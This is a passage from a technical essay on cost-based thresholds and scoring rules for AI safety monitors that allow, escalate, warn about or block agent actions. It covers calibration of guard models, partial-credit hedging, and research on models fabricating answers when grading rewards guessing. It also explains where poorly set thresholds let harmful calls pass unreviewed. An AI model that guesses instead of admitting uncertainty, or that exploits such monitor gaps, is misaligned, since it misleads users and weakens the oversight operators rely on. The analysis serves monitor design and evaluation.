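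A second, much simpler model then estimates the probability that the first model's answer is right. It uses the probabilities behind that answer, the first model's stated confidence, and whether the first model called the case inconclusive. A person reviews the item if the estimate falls below a threshold, which Bachar and colleagues chose by trying values from 0.35 to 0.70 on separate validation data.

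They calculated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of a mistake from the revenue a company would lose when undetected errors drove customers away. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as a mistake. They used one figure for all mistakes, so leaving up a harmful post counted the same as taking down a harmless one.

On a set of texts where GPT-4o mini made 150 mistakes, the new system's reported cost was $38, compared with $132 for the best simpler method and $127 for always trusting the model. The simpler method used only the gap between the model's two most probable answers. It escalated 331 items, while the new system escalated 148.

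The $38 overstates the saving because the cost formula credits each caught mistake twice. It leaves caught mistakes out of the mistake count, then subtracts their cost again. The published figures imply that reviewers caught about 100 of the 150 mistakes. Without the second credit, Bachar and colleagues' system cost about $123 and the simpler method about $219. Their system was still much better at choosing what to escalate, but it saved only about $4 compared with never escalating.

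At that price, an escalation saves money only if the model's answer has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. About 68% of the escalated answers were wrong, which leaves little room for savings. In a yes-or-no task where both kinds of mistake cost the same, an operator who knew that an answer was 64% likely to be wrong could reverse it instead of escalating. The ratio of 0.64 is above Chow's limit of one half, so escalation could save money only where reversing the answer was not an option, for instance because the model had called the case inconclusive.

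### Estimating the costs for a monitor

The warning range depends only on the ratios between M, F and r, so an operator doesn't need their absolute values. The cost of a review, r, is the easiest to estimate. The operator can use logs to measure how long people take to answer, then add the cost of interrupting them and of keeping the agent waiting. To estimate F, the operator can look at what happens after a needless block. If the agent quickly finds another way to do the task, as Codex sometimes did, F may be very small.

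M is harder to estimate because serious incidents are rare and vary enormously. It helps to estimate M separately for each type of action. If a review takes one minute and overwriting a colleague's test results means an hour of repeated work, M is 60 and asking is worthwhile when p is above 0.017. If publishing a password means 100 hours of cleaning up, M is 6,000 and asking is worthwhile when p is above 0.00017. With a perfect reviewer, the upper limit on p is the same for both actions, because it depends only on r and F.

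An operator without good figures can set r/M by deciding how many reviews they would accept to stop one harmful action. If they would accept 100, r/M is 0.01. Chow showed in 1970 that the threshold t works as the same kind of exchange rate. At t = 0.01, preventing one more mistake takes about 100 more rejections.

If even that is too hard, the operator can limit how often the monitor escalates. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) sets a separate limit on abstentions for each class. Pietraszek turned to limits partly because the assumed cost of abstaining strongly affected how often the classifier abstained.

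The table shows how the range changes when one or two assumptions change. The first row is the starting case, with M = 100, F = 10, r = 1 and a perfect reviewer.

| Change from the starting case | Warning range | Best verdict at p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01–0.90 | Escalate |
| M = 200 | 0.005–0.90 | Escalate |
| F = 5 | 0.01–0.80 | Escalate |
| Reviewer misses 10% | 0.011–0.45 | Escalate |
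| Reviewer misses 30% | 0.014–0.225 | Block |
| Reviewer misses 30%, M = 50 | 0.029–0.36 | Escalate |
| Reviewer misses 30%, M = 200 | 0.007–0.129 | Block |

A higher M extends the range downwards. It also lowers the upper end, but only when the reviewer misses some harm, and the monitor should then block more of the cases it would otherwise ask about. The reviewer's miss rate has the largest effect in the table, and an operator can measure it by slipping actions with known answers into the review queue.

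Small errors in the estimated costs can greatly change the number of warnings without changing the total cost much. If M is really 110 instead of 100, a perfect reviewer should also see the 900 calls at 0.01, and the number of reviews jumps from 80 to 980. But an operator who keeps allowing those calls loses only 0.1 on each, or 90 in all, because the two best verdicts cost almost the same near the edge of the range. When the estimates are rough, an operator can therefore reasonably choose the edge that gives people a manageable number of reviews.

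Errors in p also matter most near the thresholds. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of each threshold a probability is on. If the upper threshold is 0.8, for example, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. But with a lower threshold of 0.01, the monitor has to distinguish a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%, and it may have few harmful examples to learn from. Yu and colleagues had this problem with a model they trained to predict the river classifier's mistakes. It ranked risky days slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, but it had only 1,195 training examples from which to find a threshold of 0.01. It sent 44% of days to review and cost 0.567 a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule.

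Language models do not reliably apply an operator's costs on their own. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions such as whether a loan application would be approved, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Neither size nor model family explained the differences.

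If a wrong answer is four times as bad as an escalation, a model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. Stating this ratio in the prompt raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct choices between acting and escalating only from 62.0% to 63.9%. When the model could also reason at length, its share reached 78.8%. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 75.8% with the ratio in the prompt, and to 87.1% with more reasoning as well. If the monitor's p is reasonably accurate, an operator can avoid these errors by applying the warning range in ordinary code rather than leaving the choice to the model.

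## How partial credit leads a monitor to hedge

An operator who has worked out a warning range still needs a score for training a monitor or choosing between two versions of one. When the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", a common choice gives 1 point for a correct firm verdict, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed partial credit, c, between 0 and 1, for any warning. The value of c determines which cases the monitor should warn about to score well. In the worked example, no value of c produces the range the operator wants.

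### One credit for every warning

If the probability of harm is p, allowing earns 1 − p points on average, blocking earns p, and warning earns the partial credit c. A warning scores better than allowing when p is above 1 − c, and better than blocking when p is below c. Both can be true only if c is above 0.5, because choosing whichever of allow or block is more likely to be correct earns at least 0.5 on average.

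The last column of the table shows how many warnings a monitor gives on the 1,000 tool calls in the worked example if it maximises its expected score.

| Credit c | Where warning scores best | Warnings per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Nowhere (a three-way tie at p = 0.5) | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3–0.7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1–0.9 | 80, and a tie on 20 more |
| 1 | Everywhere between 0 and 1 | 1,000 |

The number of warnings rises in jumps as c increases. The monitor scores 0.75 for each of the 80 calls at 0.25 if it allows them, so it starts warning about them once c passes 0.75. Above 0.90 it also warns about the 20 calls it used to block, and above 0.99 it warns about everything. This is Chow's 1970 rule, with 1 − c as the loss from a rejection relative to the loss from a mistake.

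A monitor that warns about every call earns c per call without reading any of them. Whether that is a good score depends on the test set. In the worked example, with c = 0.9, always warning earns 900 points, less than the 953 earned by allowing everything, because harm is rare. On a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless cases, as the AgentTrust test set nearly is, always allowing earns half the points and always warning still earns 90%. A monitor that returned only firm verdicts and got 85% of them right would rank below one that could not tell harmful actions from harmless ones and always warned.

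The mix of cases also changes p. Suppose a developer repeats the 47 harmful calls until they make up half of the training data. A monitor calibrated to that mix would raise the probability from 0.01 to 0.17 for some calls and from 0.25 to 0.87 for others. Both new values are between 0.1 and 0.9, so with c = 0.9 a warning scores best for all of these calls. In ordinary traffic, the monitor would warn about 980 of every 1,000 calls.

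### Separate credits for harmful and harmless cases

A developer may want to give more credit for a warning that came before real harm than for one about a harmless action. Call these credits a and b. A warning then earns pa + (1 − p)b on average. Comparing this with 1 − p for allowing and p for blocking gives the warning range

(1 − b) / (1 − b + a) < p < b / (b + 1 − a).

The range exists only if a + b is above 1. If a and b both equal c, it becomes the earlier range from 1 − c to c.

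With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the monitor should warn when p is between 0.385 and 0.714. At p = 0.6, a warning earns 0.68, blocking earns 0.60 and allowing earns 0.40. At p = 0.25, a warning earns 0.575 and allowing earns 0.75, so the monitor should allow all 80 doubtful calls.

The credit for harmless cases, b, strongly affects how likely harm must be before a monitor warns. Warning starts to improve the monitor's expected score when the odds of harm reach (1 − b)/a. For the monitor to warn about calls with a 1% chance of harm, b has to be about 0.99, even if a is 1. A developer who cuts b to discourage needless warnings therefore removes the warnings about unlikely harms first, and these may be the ones most wanted by an operator who considers misses very harmful.

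Some tests count a harmful action as caught whether the monitor warned about it or blocked it, so a = 1. If they also penalise a needless warning less than a needless block, blocking never scores better than warning, because the two score the same on harmful actions and the warning scores higher on harmless ones. With b = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the expected score is 0.995 for a warning and 0.99 for a block. A monitor that maximised this score would therefore never block an action unless it was certain the action was harmful. If its warnings were non-blocking, a command that was 99% likely to wipe a disk would run.

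The strict reading of a label such as "controversial" sets a = 1 and b = 0. Warning and blocking then earn the same credit on every case, so the score creates no incentive to choose one over the other.

### The range that the operator wants

The cost calculation gave different warning ranges for different kinds of warning. With M = 100 and F = 10, they were:

| Kind of warning | Lowest-cost range | Range rewarded by c = 0.9 |
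|---|---|---|
| Escalation to a perfect reviewer | 0.01–0.90 | 0.1–0.9 |
| Escalation to a reviewer who misses 30% | 0.014–0.225 | 0.1–0.9 |
| Non-blocking warning that prevents 20% of the harm | 0.025–0.106 | 0.1–0.9 |

A single credit always gives a range centred on 0.5, because it weights misses and false alarms equally. For the perfect reviewer, c = 0.99 would set the lower end correctly and c = 0.90 would set the upper end correctly, but no single value does both.

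The mismatch can produce too few warnings as well as too many. With c = 0.9, the monitor allows a call with p = 0.05, for an expected loss of 5, when sending it to a perfect reviewer would have reduced the loss to 1. If the warnings are non-blocking, the same credit produces hedging. The monitor warns about the 80 calls with p = 0.25, for an expected loss of 20.5 each, although blocking them would reduce that to 7.5. This raises the monitor's score but increases the operator's expected loss by 1,040 in total.

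Setting a and b separately can move each end of the warning range independently, but the range always includes p = 0.5. At that point, both firm verdicts have an expected score of 0.5, and a warning earns the average of a and b, which is above 0.5 if warning is the best choice at any value of p. The second and third ranges in the table end well below 0.5, so to produce them the developer would also have to change the scores of 1 and 0 for firm verdicts.

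### When abstaining earns nothing

Developers of models that answer questions have the opposite problem. The usual test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this encourages models to make up answers. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right, which gives it an expected score above zero.

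A monitor has only two firm verdicts, allow and block, so the likelier one has at least a 0.5 chance of being right. Warning for a credit below 0.5 therefore never improves the monitor's expected score. When a question has hundreds of possible answers, a much smaller credit can favor abstaining. Someone guessing a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so abstaining for a credit of even 0.01 would score better on average.

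Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. From its instructions, they infer that "I don't know" would score perhaps 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with some factual errors 5 or 6.

A comparison tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but a credit of 0.08 for each abstention would reverse the order. If the credit were above about 0.44, a model that declined every question would beat both of them. The useful values here therefore lie between 0.08 and 0.44, high enough to avoid rewarding guessing and low enough to avoid rewarding a model for declining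 everything.

The proposed remedy is to state the scoring in the prompt, an approach called an open rubric. If the prompt offers a credit t for abstaining, a model should answer only when its probability of being right is above t. Deducting L points for wrong answers and giving nothing for abstaining produces the same rule when t = L/(1 + L). A threshold of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a penalty of 3, misprinted as 2 in the earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that when the threshold is hidden, no single model can be best at every penalty unless it is always right. When the prompt states the threshold, one model can adjust to each. It also recommends adding thresholds to established benchmarks, because developers pay less attention to separate hallucination tests.

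Kalai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score, from 0.49 to 0.36 for Grok 4. With a stated penalty of 1 for errors, it raised every model's score, from 0.22 to 0.26 for Grok 4. Of the two scoring methods, only the open rubric would have led a developer to adopt the safeguard.

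Stating the penalty also helped without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) dispute that incentives are the cause. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, they argue that a language model only continues text plausibly and has no representation of what it does or doesn't know. On this view, a model can learn to write "I don't know" but can't tell when to. They propose an external checker that tests each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails.

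The SimpleQA figures are hard to reconcile with the strong form of this argument. GPT-5-mini was right 21.8% of the time when the prompt required it to answer every question. When it was allowed to decline, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. Whatever the mechanism, it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. An external checker may still be more reliable where there is a store of facts to check against, but a monitor judging a new install script can't look up what the script will do.

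*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises the narrower objection that Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to both missing knowledge and bad incentives without separating the two empirically. A model may invent an answer because the scoring rewards guessing or because it can't detect that it is guessing, and changing the score addresses only the first cause. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold, and that dividing replies into right, wrong and abstaining leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess...".

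### Whether models respond to stated stakes

The warning ranges derived from c, a and b assume a monitor that picks the verdict with the highest expected score. Selection can produce such a monitor even if the model has no information about the scoring rule, because a developer who keeps the highest-scoring version will keep one that hedges. If the developer instead writes the scoring rule into the prompt, the model has to estimate its chance of being right, work out the threshold and compare the two.

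In several tests, models mostly failed to abstain when the penalty for a wrong answer made abstaining the better choice. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with stated penalties of 1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At that error rate, answering every question with a penalty of 25 loses about 1.6 points per question, while abstaining loses nothing. Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that prompts were not enough and turned to training.

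Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models how confident they were. Neither the models' confidence nor how often they abstained changed much as the stated penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. Wang and colleagues then made that decision in code, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above the threshold implied by the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-nano's score, rescaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169.

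All ten scores were still below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining. The threshold was right, but the models were so overconfident that too many wrong answers passed it. An operator who applies a warning range in code faces the same problem if p is badly calibrated.

It is unclear why the models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded more to the stakes. One possible reason is that their prompts offered credit for abstaining instead of threatening a penalty, but a small check with penalties suggested similar results. Another is that SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and gaps in knowledge may be easier to recognise than flaws in a chain of reasoning.

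How a prompt offers the option to abstain can affect the abstention rate far more than the number of points does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models, using the wording of Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 without it. One version was inconsistent on as many as 40% of the questions, for example by abstaining at a low threshold but answering at a higher one.

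Misjudging their own knowledge was not the only reason these models failed. In a separate test, Moon gave them a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where ignoring the threshold scores 0 and following the rule exactly scores 1, they averaged 0.037. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. For monitors, the result suggests that adding a line to the prompt describing the warning verdict could produce many more warnings without making the monitor more sensitive to the stakes. A developer can check this by changing only the stakes and seeing whether the verdicts change.

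The experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju come closer to a monitor's task, because the model chooses between acting on its own judgement and passing the case to a person. The models predicted whether loan applicants would be approved, whether hotel guests would cancel, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth task used moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each prompt included a clue from a simple statistical model, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made its prediction first and then decided whether to act on it or escalate.

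All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, so they did use the clue. The table compares the accuracy at which each switched from escalating to acting.

| Smaller or older model | Switching point | Its counterpart | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
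| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | Mistral Small 24B | 85% |

A switching point over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the clue indicated perfect accuracy. In these runs, nobody had told the models how bad a mistake would be. GPT-5-mini behaved as if a mistake were about twice as bad as an escalation, and GPT-5-nano as if it were 11 times as bad. These ratios correspond to c values of 0.53 and 0.91, respectively, in the single-credit score. Two monitors with the same instructions could therefore warn at very different rates before the developer had set any score.

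DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the clue and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. Overconfidence lowers the true accuracy at which a model starts to act by the same number of points. A model that should act only above 75% accuracy, but overestimates its accuracy by 27 points, starts acting at a true accuracy of 48%.

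Qwen3.5-9B made much better choices only with both the cost ratio and longer reasoning. With longer reasoning alone, its share of correct choices stayed at about 62%. Its predictions improved, but it also escalated less often, so it acted in cases it should have escalated.

Training worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the clue, turn it into an error rate, multiply that by the cost of a mistake and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The examples covered three of the tasks and cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of test cases, including those from the film task, which it had not seen in training.

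The calculation is easy when the prompt gives the accuracy, but a monitor usually doesn't have that figure. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed it from the prompt, the share of correct choices on hotel bookings and loans fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%. This mattered little at extreme cost ratios, where the right choice hardly depends on the exact accuracy. But at a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

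## Building a scoring rule that rewards the intended verdict

A single credit for warnings always gives a warning range centred on 0.5, which few operators want. A developer can instead start from the range the operator wants and derive a score from it. If the monitor reports its probability of harm, p, the developer can score that number and let ordinary code turn it into a verdict. If the monitor returns only a verdict, the developer can build a score under which the best verdict changes exactly at the two ends of the range.

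### Scoring the probability itself

A score for probabilities is useful only if a monitor can't improve it by reporting something other than what it believes. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Much of the theory grew out of weather forecasting, economics and psychology in the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

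The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if harm follows and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The table compares the Brier score with the absolute difference for a call where the monitor's own estimate of the probability of harm, p, is 0.25.

| Reported probability | Brier score if harm follows | Brier score if not | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute difference |
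|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The expected Brier score is lowest for the honest report, 0.25. In general, it equals p(1 − p) plus the squared distance between the report and p, so any report other than p raises it.

The expected absolute difference is lowest at a report of 0 when p is below a half and at a report of 1 when p is above a half. Mitchell and Ferro use this score in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts* to show how a plausible score can go wrong. A monitor trained on it would report 0 for all 80 doubtful calls in the worked example, and the code would allow them.

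A score can also be proper without being strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery's example gives one point if the outcome the forecaster rated more likely occurs. Reports of 0.55 and 0.99 get the same score, so the rule gives the monitor no incentive to report the more accurate number, even though code with a threshold at 0.90 would treat them differently.

Even strictly proper scores differ in which errors they penalise most. Suppose the operator's warning range is 0.01–0.90, as it was with a perfect reviewer. If a monitor reports 0.005 for a call whose true p is 0.02, the code allows the call when it should have escalated. If the monitor reports 0.40 when the true p is 0.25, the verdict is unchanged. The Brier score penalises the second error, which is harmless, 100 times as heavily as the first. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual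 outcome, penalises it only about four times as heavily.

Gneiting and Raftery credit Schervish with showing that, under mild conditions, a proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of much simpler scores, one for each possible threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives a threshold q the weight 1/(q(1 − q)), which is about 25 times as large at 0.01 as at 0.5. This suits an operator with a low threshold, but a report of exactly zero incurs an infinite penalty if harm follows, so a few mislabelled examples can dominate the total.

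Keeping the probability separate from the verdict also lets the operator change M, F or r without retraining the monitor, and operators who set these values differently can share one monitor.

### Whether guard models' probabilities are good enough

A proper score rewards accurate probabilities but can't guarantee them. Ordinary language model training already uses the logarithmic score, under the name cross-entropy, but the resulting guard models can still be badly overconfident.

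*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, by Liu, Huang and colleagues (October 2024), covers nine open guard models and 12 public benchmarks. The researchers took the probabilities each model gave to its two answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and rescaled them to add up to one. They then calculated the expected calibration error by grouping predictions by confidence, finding the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of predictions that were right, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

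The lowest average calibration errors were 14.4% for user prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). Errors also varied widely between datasets. The original Llama Guard had an error of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation data and 68.1% on the harmful requests in HarmBench. When Liu and colleagues tested WildGuard on prompts disguised to get past safeguards, it still classified them well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that classifies well also gives good probabilities.

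On one of the prompt sets, most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. Overconfidence like this leaves few predictions in the warning range. If a guard reports 0.97 for actions that turn out harmful 75% of the time, code with an upper threshold of 0.90 will block them all without asking anyone.

All nine guards date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better. But the general-purpose models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026 were also overconfident, so a developer should measure calibration before relying on it.

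A monitor with a low calibration error can still produce many wrong verdicts for an operator whose lower threshold is 0.01. Suppose 900 of 1,000 calls have a true p of 0.02 and the monitor reports 0.002 for each. This adds only 1.6 percentage points to the expected calibration error. But the code allows all 900 calls instead of escalating them, which raises the operator's expected loss by 900. The developer needs to check calibration close to each threshold, and near 0.01 that takes many labelled cases.

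Liu and colleagues also tried two corrections that require no retraining. Temperature scaling divides the model's log-odds by a constant fitted to labelled examples. With a constant of 2, a probability of 0.99 becomes about 0.91 and one of 0.01 becomes about 0.09. Contextual calibration estimates the model's bias towards one answer when the input has no content, then removes it, so it works without labelled examples. It worked better on user prompts, while temperature scaling helped more with responses. Both corrections leave the cases in the same order of risk, so a harmful call that a guard ranks below hundreds of harmless ones will still rank below them afterwards.

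Since the order doesn't change, a developer can also skip the correction and set a threshold directly on the monitor's raw score. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does this for a monitor that follows a conversation and raises an alarm as soon as its safety signal drops below the threshold. The developer picks a limit on false alarms, say 5%, and collects n conversations known to be safe. The method selects the most sensitive threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than 5%, where k is the number of those conversations that would trigger an alarm. With 199 safe conversations, at most nine can trigger one. If later conversations come from the same distribution, the false-alarm rate will average no more than 5%.

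The limit held for this method in their experiments, but Schirmer and colleagues conclude that such a monitor can perform no better than its signal allows. A small model trained to detect harm in unfinished text caught nearly all the harmful outputs in the dataset it was built for. Llama Guard, used on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, never reached 80%.

A limit on false alarms also differs from a warning range. In the worked example, warning about or blocking every call at 0.25 or above produces 62 false alarms among 953 harmless calls, or 6.5%. With a 5% limit, the monitor would have to allow the 80 calls at 0.25, for an expected loss of 25 each, compared with a loss of 1 for each review.

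### A charge at each boundary

Some monitors return only a verdict, so the developer has to score the verdict itself. Suppose a monitor reports only whether the probability of harm, p, is above or below a single boundary, t. The developer assigns a penalty of t if the monitor reports "above" and no harm follows, and 1 − t if it reports "below" and harm follows. The expected penalty is (1 − p)t for "above" and p(1 − t) for "below". These are equal when p = t, and "above" has the lower expected penalty whenever p is higher than t. At t = 0.01, the penalty for a miss is 99 times the penalty for a false alarm.

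Three verdicts need two boundaries. "Allow" means p is below both, "warn" means it is between them, and "block" means it is above both. The score for a verdict is the sum of the penalties at the two boundaries, each multiplied by a positive weight. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2022) gives this score for forecasts such as a low, medium or high chance of lightning. Mitchell and Ferro prove that every strictly proper score for such ranges has this form, apart from an added amount that depends only on the outcome and so can't affect the choice of verdict.

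With boundaries at 0.01 and 0.90, and weights of 100 and 10, the charges are as follows.

| Verdict | No harm follows | Harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 100 × 0.99 + 10 × 0.10 = 100 |
| Escalate | 100 × 0.01 = 1 | 10 × 0.10 = 1 |
| Block | 100 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.90 = 10 | 0 |

These are the operator's original costs of 100 for a miss, 1 for a review and 10 for a needless block. For any costs that leave room for a warning range, weights of M and F at the boundaries r/M and 1 − r/F reproduce the cost table. Scoring each verdict by its cost to the operator is therefore already consistent, meaning that a monitor gets its best expected score by following the operator's rule for choosing verdicts.

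If the training software expects rewards between 0 and 1, the developer can subtract each penalty from 100 and divide by 100. A miss then scores 0, a correct firm verdict 1, a warning 0.99 and a needless block 0.90. Warnings still get partial credit, and so do needless blocks, which the usual scheme scores no higher than misses.

The single-credit score from the previous section, which gives c for every warning, is equivalent to setting M and F to 1 and r to 1 − c. It is therefore also consistent, but for a range from 1 − c to c. The hedging came from using it for an operator who wanted a different range.

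The construction can also produce escalation ranges that no pair of credits for escalating could give if a right firm verdict earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0. When the reviewer missed 30% of harmful actions, escalation was best only when the probability of harm was between 0.014 and 0.225. Escalating a harmful action then carries an average loss of 31, made up of 1 for the review and 30 for the harm the reviewer misses. Weights of 70 at the lower boundary and 40 at the upper one reproduce the whole table.

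Changing the weights never changes which verdict is best for a given p, but it can change which of two imperfect monitors ranks higher. Suppose a perfect reviewer should have seen the 80 calls with p = 0.25, but one monitor allows them and another blocks them. With weights of 100 and 10, allowing the calls adds 1,920 to the expected total and blocking them adds 520. With both weights set to 1, allowing them adds about 19 and blocking them adds 52. A developer using equal weights would choose the monitor that allows the calls, although its mistakes are nearly four times as bad for the operator.

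Mitchell and Ferro prove that applying the Brier score to the midpoint of each verdict's range, as if that were the monitor's forecast, is proper only if all the ranges are equally wide. With boundaries at 0.01 and 0.90, the midpoints are 0.005, 0.455 and 0.95. The monitor scores best by choosing the midpoint nearest to p, so it starts warning at 0.23 instead of 0.01 and blocking at about 0.70 instead of 0.90. A call with a 20% chance of harm would run without a review.

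The monitor's average score may not reveal this. Mitchell and Ferro took real rain forecasts and worked out which range a forecaster would publish to get the best midpoint score. For forecasts made 12 hours ahead, that range excluded the forecaster's own probability 5% of the time at Heathrow and 11.5% at Perth. The forecasters' measured skill hardly changed.

### Which verdicts a score can elicit

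The same reasoning shows that any score based on outcomes can make each verdict best over only one unbroken interval of p. The expected cost of a verdict is a straight line in p. With the costs above, it is 100p for allowing, 1 for escalating and 10(1 − p) for blocking, and the best verdict at any p is the one whose line is lowest there. As p rises, a line that has stopped being the lowest can't become the lowest again. Conversely, adding up boundary charges produces a score for any set of ordered intervals. Mitchell and Ferro describe this as a special case of more general results by Nicolas Lambert, David Pennock, Yoav Shoham and others.

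A monitor that can both escalate and issue non-blocking warnings needs three boundaries between its verdicts. In the earlier example, where a warning cost 0.1 to read and prevented 20% of the harm, the boundaries are 0.005, about 0.011 and 0.90. Giving them weights of 20, 80 and 10, respectively, makes the scoring rule reproduce the operator's costs.

Some sets of verdicts are impossible to reward this way. A developer might want a monitor to return "sure" or "unsure", with "sure" covering both very low and very high values of p. No score based on whether harm followed can make each answer best exactly where the developer wants it, because "sure" would need two separate intervals of p. Splitting "sure" into "allow" and "block" solves the problem.

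With more than two possible outcomes, the condition is stricter. If an action may do no harm, moderate harm or severe harm, the monitor's belief consists of three probabilities, which we can plot as a point in a triangle. An abstract from Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop* states the general rule for a finite set of reports. Payments can give a forecaster a strict incentive to report truthfully only if the reports divide the possible beliefs into a power diagram. A power diagram assigns each point to the centre with the smallest squared distance, after subtracting a fixed weight for each centre, so the borders between regions are straight. One natural rule is to warn whenever the three probabilities are spread too evenly, as measured by their entropy. That rule has a curved border, so no score for a fixed set of verdicts rewards it exactly.

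### Grading the harm

In the boundary scores above, harm either happens or doesn't. A developer who uses warnings for moderate harm, such as the deleted build cache, needs a score that takes severity into account. Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology built one for tiered weather warnings, called FIRM ("fixed risk multicategory").

The developer first divides the harm into levels and decides which verdict is right for each. The risk parameter, α, then sets the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm at α to 1 − α. With α = 0.75, a miss is three times as bad. Finally, each border between levels gets a weight for how much it matters to be on the correct side of it. Taggart and colleagues' example has three levels of rainfall and weights of 1 and 4. Applied to a monitor, the same numbers give this penalty matrix:

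| Verdict | No harm | Moderate harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Warn | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Block | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |

Allowing an action that does severe harm is a miss at both borders, so the penalty is 0.75 × 1 plus 0.75 × 4. Blocking a harmless action is a false alarm at both, so the penalty is 0.25 × 1 plus 0.25 × 4.

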